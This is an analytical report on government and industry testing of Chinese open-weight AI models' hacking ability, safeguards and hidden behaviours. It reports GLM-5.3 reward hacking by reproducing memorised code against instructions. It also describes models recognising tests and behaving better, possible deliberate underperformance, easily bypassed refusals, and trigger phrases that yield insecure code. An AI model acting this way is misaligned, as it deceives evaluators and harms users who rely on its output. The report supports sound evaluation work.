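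The security company Irregular, which had found GLM-5.2 unable to complete any of its chained attack scenarios, also tested Kimi K3. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular suggested that the gap to the frontier might be shrinking on some long cyber tasks. It thought the remaining gap lay more in reliability and efficiency than in security knowledge. This is consistent with Kimi K3 completing the range once but usually stalling around the middle.

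### No full exploits in 41 tasks

A count of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If K3 had the same chance *p* of a full exploit on each of the 41 flaws, its chance of failing on all of them would be (1 − *p*)^41. The largest value of *p* that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time is given by

(1 − *p*)^41 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.07

K3 could therefore have a success rate of up to about 7 per cent and still score zero. The leading American models had a success rate of about 49 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

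But the flaws are not equally hard to exploit. The 7 per cent is still an upper limit on K3's average chance across the 41 if the attempts are independent, but its chance on a particular flaw could be much higher. If it had an even chance on one flaw and no chance on the other 40, its average would be about 1 per cent, and half of all such tests would produce no full exploit. An attacker who knew which flaw it was could expect a working tool after a few attempts.

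All 41 flaws are in V8, so the limit can't be extended to other software. It also doesn't account for better elicitation. Kang and colleagues roughly doubled another Chinese open-weight model's ExploitBench score by making it work for longer, and nobody has shown that K3 would gain less.

GLM-5.2 achieved no full exploits either, so K3's lead of eight percentage points comes entirely from partial progress, such as reproducing a crash or gaining limited control over memory.

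### Overall ability from a single benchmark

The institutes also placed K3 on CAISI's scale of cyber ability, using a method based on item response theory. They warn that K3's estimate has a wider margin of error than those of the other models because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the others are based on several kinds of cyber task.

Like the margin CAISI gave for V4 Pro, this margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmark, and that choice can determine which of two models ranks higher. In CAISI's earlier results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 percentage points on ExploitBench but lost to it by five on a set of hacking challenges. K3 might do better or worse on code-breaking, web applications or reverse engineering, but the joint assessment gives no separate scores for these.

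The institutes did not estimate how many months K3 lags behind American models. The Decoder thought the results fitted UK AISI's earlier range of four to seven months, but nobody has matched K3 to an older American model, which is how UK AISI got that range.

The Decoder also saw the cyber scores as support for White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn programming but little about attacks. This would explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. A shortage of hacking material in Moonshot's own training data would also explain it, so the scores are weak evidence of distillation. Semafor noted that some experts doubted the accusation.

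### A result within a week

CAISI took about five weeks to publish its results on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and covered four domains. It took a month for GLM-5.2. The K3 assessment took one week and covered one domain. Some proposals would have the government assess a new model within 72 hours, less than half the time the institutes took on K3.

They had reason to hurry, because people were already drawing conclusions about K3. Within hours of its launch, it topped the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. NDTV reported that Arena's head thought it could make investors rethink their assumptions about the industry, while White House adviser David Sacks used it to argue against heavy regulation. The day before the assessment appeared, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had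 "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

Shen presented the joint assessment as a challenge to this anxiety in Washington. The results do challenge it on hacking, but much of the excitement was about K3's skill at everyday coding, which the institutes did not test. A model can be only weeks behind at building websites even if it is much further behind at attacking browsers.

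The early result was useful to people who defend networks. Four days before K3 was due to be available for download, they learned that it could carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network and that its safeguards would not hinder it. Another month of testing would not have made the warning more useful. Officials who wanted to know how far behind Moonshot was, however, needed more attempts, more kinds of task and a fixed copy of the model. The institutes could have had all three after the weights came out, although K3 is expensive to run because it would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight.

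Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, leaving testers another gap of 11 days. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. A low score on cyber tests would therefore be weak evidence of what Moonshot could build if it tried. Removing the data may not even limit what others can do with the model. In October, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight biology models worked well at first, but that the effect might not survive further training by someone who holds the weights.

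## GLM-5.3, August to October 2026: the results of three outside testers compared

On 14 August 2026, four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, with more than twice the score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The new model is no bigger than GLM-5.2, and in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a base model receives after its initial training. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 separately and found that most of the improvement was real.

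### More ability from the same base model

Z.ai relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company expanded this training and built artificial environments for the model to practise in. Z.ai calls the resulting cyber skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected, which suggests they were a by-product. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Both accounts may be right, because the reported training was for finding flaws and the largest gains were in exploiting them.

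GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives 83.8 for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, and notes that nobody had verified Z.ai's results. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points could easily be luck. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4, while Mythos 5 scored 78.

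ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, showed a similar gap. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's usual speed, which favours fast models. In two hours, a model can write about 830,000 tokens at the 115 tokens per second Z.ai assumed for GLM-5.3, but only about 290,000 at the 40 it assumed for Kimi K3.

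GLM-5.2 had come out on 16 June, so the improvement appeared within two months. In July GLM-5.2 had scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in its joint assessment with UK AISI. Those scores may have been fair measures of GLM-5.2 as released, but they were a poor guide to how much Z.ai could improve the same base model. A test of released weights measures the ability that training has drawn out so far, and the owner can raise it with further training, without paying for a new base model. Anyone with enough chips can try the same with GLM-5.2's public weights, though without Z.ai's practice environments and experience.

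The gain of 30 points may be somewhat inflated. The *GLM-5.3* card describes how Z.ai ran ExploitBench only for GLM-5.3, which it tested with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, as the scaffold. Its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the 24 and 32 per cent that CAISI and UK AISI had published in July. Z.ai may have reproduced those results or simply copied them, and if it copied them, part of the gain could come from the change of scaffold. Z.ai also appears to have given GLM-5.3 credit for any flag it captured in at least one of three runs. If a model had a 23 per cent chance of capturing each flag in a single run, that rule would give it a score of

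1 − (1 − 0.23)³ ≈ 0.54

Real flags vary too much in difficulty for the effect to be that large, but a single run would probably have scored below 54.

A better scaffold can also raise scores without any training. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS says its own attack-and-defence system solved 93.6 per cent of the CyberGym tasks with GLM-5.2 and 95.0 per cent with GLM-5.3. If so, GLM-5.2 did better in NSFOCUS's system than GLM-5.3 did in Z.ai's set-up, and the gap between the two models shrank from seven points to less than two. NSFOCUS has an interest in promoting its system, so the figures need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

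### Holding back the weights

Z.ai announced the model without publishing its weights, saying it needed about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement.

An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The researcher saw it as a sign that management of such risks in China was becoming more sophisticated.

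The delay was useful, but 11 days is a short time to repair software. In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public and given it first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the Chinese model. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to the downloaded model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

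### The outside results

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Irregular's results followed in October, as described in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The main figures, with Z.ai's own for comparison, are:

| Tester and measure | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | American model |
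|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic: attempts on ExploitBench that gave a full exploit | not given | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic: success rate on 100 private tasks | 0% | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| Irregular: attack scenarios completed at least once | 0 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, different scenarios) |
| CAISI: cyber lag behind American models | 4 months | 4 months | – |

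CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It also put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Four months before 14 August was mid-April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared that month, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts them among the largest jumps in cyber ability that the British institute has seen. In July the institute could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If CAISI's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 largely did so in August.

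CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber work, so the lag had not changed. But the best open-weight model had become much more capable at that work. GLM-5.2 had matched an American model from February, and GLM-5.3 was close to those from April. That rise in ability is a greater danger to a hospital's network than any change in the lag.

### Fifty exploits and fifty-six

Anthropic's testers ran the models in environments isolated from live systems. On ExploitBench they counted only full exploits, meaning attacks the model completed. Z.ai's 54 per cent includes credit for partial progress, so it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts.

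Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 per cent, but six extra successes are too few to separate the models. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

Mythos Preview's measured success rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from 6 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 points in GLM-5.3's. Two equally capable models would differ by six or more successes over half the time. The models may still differ in capability, since Mythos Preview's true success rate could be 1.5 times GLM-5.3's.

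The attempts were probably not independent, either. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. A flaw that is hard on the first attempt is usually hard on the other nine, and repeating it adds little information about how the model would do on different flaws. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same flaw, the attempts are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

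410 / (1 + 9ρ)

If attempts on the same flaw are uncorrelated, the effective number of independent attempts is the full 410. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 75, and the margin of error on GLM-5.3's success rate grows from about 3 to about 7 percentage points. With perfect correlation, each flaw is either always or never exploited, so the 410 attempts are equivalent to only 41 independent ones. GLM-5.3's 50 successes would then represent five flaws, and its deficit of six successes would represent less than one.

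Both models were tested on the same flaws, so comparing their results flaw by flaw could recover some of this precision, but the two totals aren't enough to do that. The grouping also matters less to someone who cares only about these 41 flaws. NIST makes a related argument in its publication AI 800-3, that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results.

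Grouping also helps to explain why Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, 14 per cent, is far below the 44 per cent that Lee and Brumley, who created ExploitBench, found in the spring. They counted the flaws on which the model reached the top tier, 18 of 41, while Anthropic counted attempts. If 56 successes were spread evenly over 18 flaws, the model would have succeeded about three times in ten on each. The two set-ups may also have differed. Anthropic had worked with the benchmark's creators to measure Mythos Preview, so it had more experience of running its own model on these tasks than of running GLM-5.3.

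The evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on earlier open-weight models is much stronger. In the July tests by CAISI and UK AISI, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 produced a full exploit.

Anthropic's private benchmark is weaker evidence. It measures how often a model can take control of which instructions a program runs, and GLM-5.3 did so on 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6 per cent for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On these figures alone, even GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 is uncertain. If the two were equally capable and each of the four successes was equally likely to come from either, all four would come from GLM-5.3 one time in 16. But GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also scored zero, and luck is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's result when four other models had no successes.

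### Trials with human researchers

Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a session in which the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software.

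In another trial, the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, and gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. The researchers spent 20 minutes on the work, and running the model cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The trials are closer to real attacks than a benchmark is. Nobody had reported the browser flaws, so the model can't have learned about them from a published account. But the people using the model were security researchers, and their successes don't show how much they could have done without it, or whether a beginner would have made any progress. The 20-minute time is more informative because even an expert can contribute only so much that quickly, although knowing what to ask for may have been the hard part.

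GLM-5.3-Flash is also cheaper to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion weights, under half the full model's 753 billion. Z.ai first released it anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms as "Ox Alpha", so people were already using it before Z.ai confirmed what it was.

### Attacks with many dependent steps

Irregular tested something different, the ability to carry out a multi-step attack. Its paper *CyScenarioBench* argues that benchmarks made up of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way each step depends on earlier ones. The benchmark's scenarios draw on real incidents, and a model has to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something fails. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them.

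GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it got from an application into a network's internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's chained scenarios. Z.ai's extra training seems to have helped with the weakness testers had found in the earlier model, although GLM-5.3 still failed the other ten scenarios.

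American models have done much better in Irregular's other tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* also reports a score of 12 out of 12 for closed models. The exact 95 per cent interval is 5 to 54 per cent for GLM-5.3's three successes in 13 scenarios, and 55 to nearly 100 per cent for Astra's nine in ten, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But the sets of scenarios were different, and Astra's may have been easier or harder than GLM-5.3's, so the scores don't measure the gap between the models. The number of attempts also matters when one success is enough to complete a scenario.

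Irregular's earlier tests offer a better clue to the lag. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out eight months after GPT-5.2, so it would be about eight months behind on long attacks if it had only reached the start of that progression, and less if it had reached a later stage. Eight months is twice CAISI's estimate for cyber work in general. UK AISI had found a similar split with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on narrow tasks and about seven on a simulated attack.

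### Answers from memory

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. The model had often memorised parts of the original program during training, so it could find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which was easier than analysing the code. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs, with help from an AI agent, and found that memorised code had contributed to about 80 per cent of them. In some runs it provided an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

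The instructions for those runs did not forbid this. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns credit by ignoring a rule essential to the test.

This is a different problem from ordinary contamination, because the test questions were new and only the surrounding programs were familiar. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, and keeping the questions private may not either, if the programs are well known. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over American models. But it makes scores for finding flaws in popular software a doubtful guide to how well a model would do on private code, such as a bank's or a weapons maker's.

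The problem probably affects Z.ai's CyberGym score more than Anthropic's ExploitBench count. CyberGym tests models on known flaws, while in ExploitBench the model already has the fix and is scored on what its attack achieves. Remembering V8's source code may still help a model write that attack.

### Refusals

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple attacks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. According to Tom's Hardware, the unaltered model refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights, GLM-5.3 refused 6 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 14 per cent.

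Any effect of Z.ai's extra safety work was therefore easy to undo. But the comparison with Claude partly reflects the difference between open-weight and closed models. An American open-weight model would have been a fairer comparison for judging whether Z.ai had been unusually careless.

Tom's Hardware adds that running an altered copy of the full model takes an enormous amount of computing power. That would deter a lone criminal but not a government, and the criminal could still use GLM-5.3-Flash, which needs less. Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help.

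### What each tester stood to gain

Anthropic sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and was considering a public share offering. Its head, Dario Amodei, was also calling for slower AI development and more regulation. A report that open weights give anyone advanced hacking skills supports both the company's business and its policy position. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview made the findings more alarming, because Mythos Preview was five months old by then and, on Z.ai's own figures, the newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

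Z.ai wants customers to believe that GLM-5.3 matches restricted American models, and it presented the release as a benefit to smaller security teams and open-source developers. Its interests conflict with Anthropic's on the dangers of open weights, but both companies benefit if the model scores well, because a high score helps Z.ai's sales and strengthens Anthropic's warning. Their broadly similar results are therefore weaker evidence of the model's ability than agreement between two rivals would normally be.

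Irregular earns its money from AI security, and alarming results increase demand for its work. It also tests American models, including an OpenAI model in its *Model Evaluation*, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Z.ai's competitors. But it reported that closed models also answer from memory, which a company protecting those models would be unlikely to emphasise.

CAISI's interests are less clear. It is supposed to support American dominance in AI, and a long lag would make that dominance look greater. But Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, which a short lag would help to justify. With a lag of four months, officials can claim a lead and still worry that it is small.

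None of the four had much reason to understate GLM-5.3's capabilities. The best protection against exaggeration is that ExploitBench and GLM-5.3's weights are both public, so anyone with enough chips can repeat Anthropic's 410 attempts and publish the results for each flaw. Anthropic controls access to Mythos Preview, so outsiders need its permission to repeat that half of the comparison.

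## Capabilities and behaviours that outside tests can miss

Outsiders who rerun ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 can find out how much of a result was due to chance, but they will repeat any fault in the test. A model may have abilities that the testers' methods don't bring out, and it may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to try. Both problems are harder with a foreign model, because testers usually can't ask the developer what went into its training.

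### Ability that testers fail to draw out

Testers under-elicit a model when they get weaker performance from it than a determined user would. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's models under a treaty. They note that evaluators may lack the resources or access to get a model's best performance, and that nobody may yet have discovered the technique needed to do so. A developer, or the model itself, may also deliberately lower the model's score. The paper gives no measurements, but later experiments show how large the effect of elicitation can be.

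When Kang and colleagues kept the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro working for longer on ExploitBench, its score rose from 32 to 67 per cent with no change to its weights. On CAISI's ability scale, the gain is

400 × log₁₀((67 / 33) / (32 / 68)) ≈ 254 points

American models gained about 57 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the gain from handling one model better equalled about four and a half months of progress. That is slightly more than the lag in cyber work that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The conversion is rough because it treats all the flags as equally hard and uses a rate of progress for general ability.

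Comparisons between models, including estimates of the lag, can still hold if poor elicitation holds all the models back equally. Claims that a model cannot do something are much less reliable. For example, after another month of work on the scaffold, GLM-5.2 may still trail Opus 4.8 on a benchmark but be able to write a full exploit, which it had failed to do in earlier tests.

A tester can estimate whether more effort would help by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a minimum for what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help, but a new tool or further training still might. Further training by Z.ai more than doubled the ExploitBench score it reported for the same base model, and prompting alone could not have shown CAISI in July how much the model could improve. Scher and Thiergart think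 it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out all the capabilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

### Models that recognise a test

Many tests are easy to recognise. The network in The Last Ones has no staff defending it, the goal of hacking puzzles is to find a hidden "flag", and the mailboxes in hijacking tests belong to nobody. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is a problem if the model then behaves differently than in ordinary use.

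Suppose an agent would obey a hidden malicious instruction in a share *q* of real cases, but recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will measure

*q* × (1 − *r*)

If an agent shows a behaviour in 20 per cent of real cases but suppresses it whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the tests, the testers will report a rate of 10 per cent. More runs will make that figure more precise but will not bring it closer to 20 per cent.

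If a model recognises that it is being tested, this casts more doubt on results about its behaviour than on its successes in tests of ability. A model that writes a working exploit has the skill whether or not it knew the target was artificial. A refusal, or good behaviour with a simulated mailbox, is weaker evidence of what the model would do in real use. For example, CAISI found that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, but a ministry would still be wise to test the model on realistic mail before trusting it.

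The obvious way to check whether a model acts differently when tested is to compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this for their closed models because conversations pass through their services. CAISI and UK AISI have no such records for a downloaded Chinese model, which users run on their own machines or through many hosts. They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without its reasoning showing this.

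### Code that gets worse when the prompt changes

A model can also respond to a detail of the prompt that has nothing to do with testing. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known case, which involves DeepSeek-R1. The American security company wrote 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or encrypting data, and added a phrase about the user to the model's general instructions. In one version, CrowdStrike told the model that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The phrase was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code.

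CrowdStrike tried 121 variants, including one with no added phrase, and ran each task five times with each variant, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model graded the code for security flaws. A person independently graded 85 of the answers, and the AI model was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them.

When CrowdStrike added no extra phrase to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When CrowdStrike described the user as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent, an increase of about 43 per cent (CrowdStrike says almost 50). In a separate trial, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and one left the administrator's page open to anyone. R1 made milder mistakes on a website for a football fan club.

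Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst results, because it published a rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The suspicion is reasonable. Each variant produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also rests on 250, the rise of 8.2 percentage points over the baseline has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Chance alone would produce a rise that large in about 1.4 per cent of comparisons, or one or two of the 120 variants. The expected number is probably lower, because every variant used the same 50 tasks.

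CrowdStrike almost certainly has more precise figures. Its published lists seem to combine each of 12 general descriptions of the user with each of nine political endings (both sets include a blank), and to add 13 named organisations on their own. That makes 121 variants, so each political ending would appear in 3,000 answers. The combined rate for all the Tibet prompts would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give these combined rates. The effect is probably real, but its average size may well be smaller than the Tibetan example suggests.

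CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this affected its programming. Researchers have seen similar "emergent misalignment" elsewhere, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Another possible explanation is that R1 writes worse code for any group it treats as dangerous. CrowdStrike's tests included prompts about the Islamic State, and the rate of insecure code for those would help to distinguish the two explanations.

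The refusals are easier to interpret. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In its reasoning, R1 often planned the program in detail, sometimes after remarking that the group was sensitive, and then answered that it could not help.

### A second study, with mixed results

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a US government contractor, tried a similar experiment on newer models. Its paper, *What's in America's Code?*, compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the models to write the same software with and without saying it was for the US government, and counted the flaws. They also asked for help with American government work on subjects sensitive to Beijing.

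| Model | Change in flaws for a US government user | Refusals on tasks sensitive to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The 130 per cent figure attracted the most attention, but it seems to come from a single task. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, each model had to build an internal administration page. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. That would be enough to detect a more than twofold rise in flaws if the count was fairly steady from run to run, but it is too few to distinguish DeepSeek's 5 per cent from zero.

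Another weakness is that Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. It attributes the missing scores to refusals. The refusal rates in the table average about 35 per cent, and they cover the most sensitive tasks, so it isn't obvious how refusals could remove 70 per cent of the runs. If a model refuses some requests, the remaining answers may also be an unrepresentative sample.

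The refusal test was well designed. Booz Allen wrote requests in pairs, one about China and one about Russia, for things such as tools to detect Chinese or Russian hackers on American networks. A model that refuses only the China version isn't refusing American government work in general. Booz Allen claims that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8 per cent, though the general pattern may still be correct.

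Booz Allen found no backdoors and no evidence of deliberately inserted flaws. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, which included Claude. Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless concludes in its main report that the Chinese models it tested "should be banned". The company sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, as Help Net Security notes, so it could profit from a ban. Its results are a much stronger argument for testing each model separately than for judging all four Chinese models by nationality.

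Booz Allen says that most companies run each prompt once when they test a model before buying it. A single run cannot reveal an effect that appears only in the average of many answers. A tester needs about 400 answers to each version of the prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent at the usual level of significance.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare trigger

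CrowdStrike and Booz Allen knew roughly which subjects to try. If testers have no idea what sets a behaviour off, they can only send a wide range of prompts and hope to come across it. Let *f* be the share of ordinary prompts that trigger the behaviour. If testers draw *n* prompts at random from the same mix, the chance that they miss it every time is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

For a behaviour that appears in 1 prompt in 100,000 and a test of 10,000 prompts, this is

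(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

So the testers have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing. Other combinations give these chances of missing the behaviour:

| Number of random tests | Triggered by 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 15% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 90% |
| 30,250 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 74% |
| 300,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

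The first row has as many prompts as CAISI's set of political questions for DeepSeek, and the third has as many as CrowdStrike sent to each model. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/*f* random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering the behaviour at least once.

Rare behaviours can still matter in use. Airbnb's customer support assistant runs on a customised version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 interactions would appear there about 290 times a year, but a test of 10,000 interactions would probably miss it.

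The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that testers recognise the behaviour when they see it, but they could miss a slightly higher rate of programming errors more easily than a refusal. If they notice the behaviour only a share *d* of the time, the chance of missing it becomes (1 − *fd*)^*n*. The Tibetan prompt led to about 8 more vulnerable answers per 100, so with *d* at 0.08, 300,000 random tests would miss a 1-in-100,000 trigger 79 per cent of the time. Any extra flaw that did appear would look like the ordinary ones.

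The formula also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. Someone who planted a backdoor would choose a phrase that nobody types by accident, so random testing would almost never trigger it, while the attacker could trigger it at any time. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem, because the behaviour appears only when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Testers are more likely to find a hidden behaviour when they can guess what triggers it. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political subjects were fairly easy to anticipate. Sending 250 prompts about Tibet will reveal more about how a model reacts to Tibet than sending 10,000 prompts across all subjects, but if the testers find no problem, that result covers only the subjects they chose.

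### The House committees' warning and a reply

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its fifth finding is that the risks grow with the models' abilities, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security.

The finding claims both that risks are growing and that ordinary evaluations can miss them, and these claims need different evidence. Bot Mutiny describes some of what the committees cite, including research on less secure code and assessments of Z.ai's newest open-weight model by NIST and an American developer. The committees also cite an estimate that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for $4,400. The assessments and the refusal rates support the first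 claim, but they come from fairly ordinary evaluations, so they can't show that such evaluations miss anything. Only the research on code supports the second claim, and it does so moderately well, because a standard programming benchmark would not have mentioned Tibet.

In a reply published by Lawfare, an American website on national security law, Uren (2026) calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system probably has hidden security risks, and that companies should allow for them wherever a model comes from. He is reassured that the delivery company DoorDash treats everything its models produce as untrusted, checks model files with cryptographic hashes and uses several overlapping guardrails. The hashes, however, can prove only that nobody changed the file after its release, not that the original model behaves well.

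Uren is right that the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. CrowdStrike expects that other models may have trigger words too, and Claude's code also changed with the user's identity, though for the better. Outsiders can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model, which they cannot do with Claude. But his argument doesn't show that the risks are equal. Chinese law requires developers to align models with the state's values, which makes certain triggers more likely in Chinese models, so testers know where to look first.

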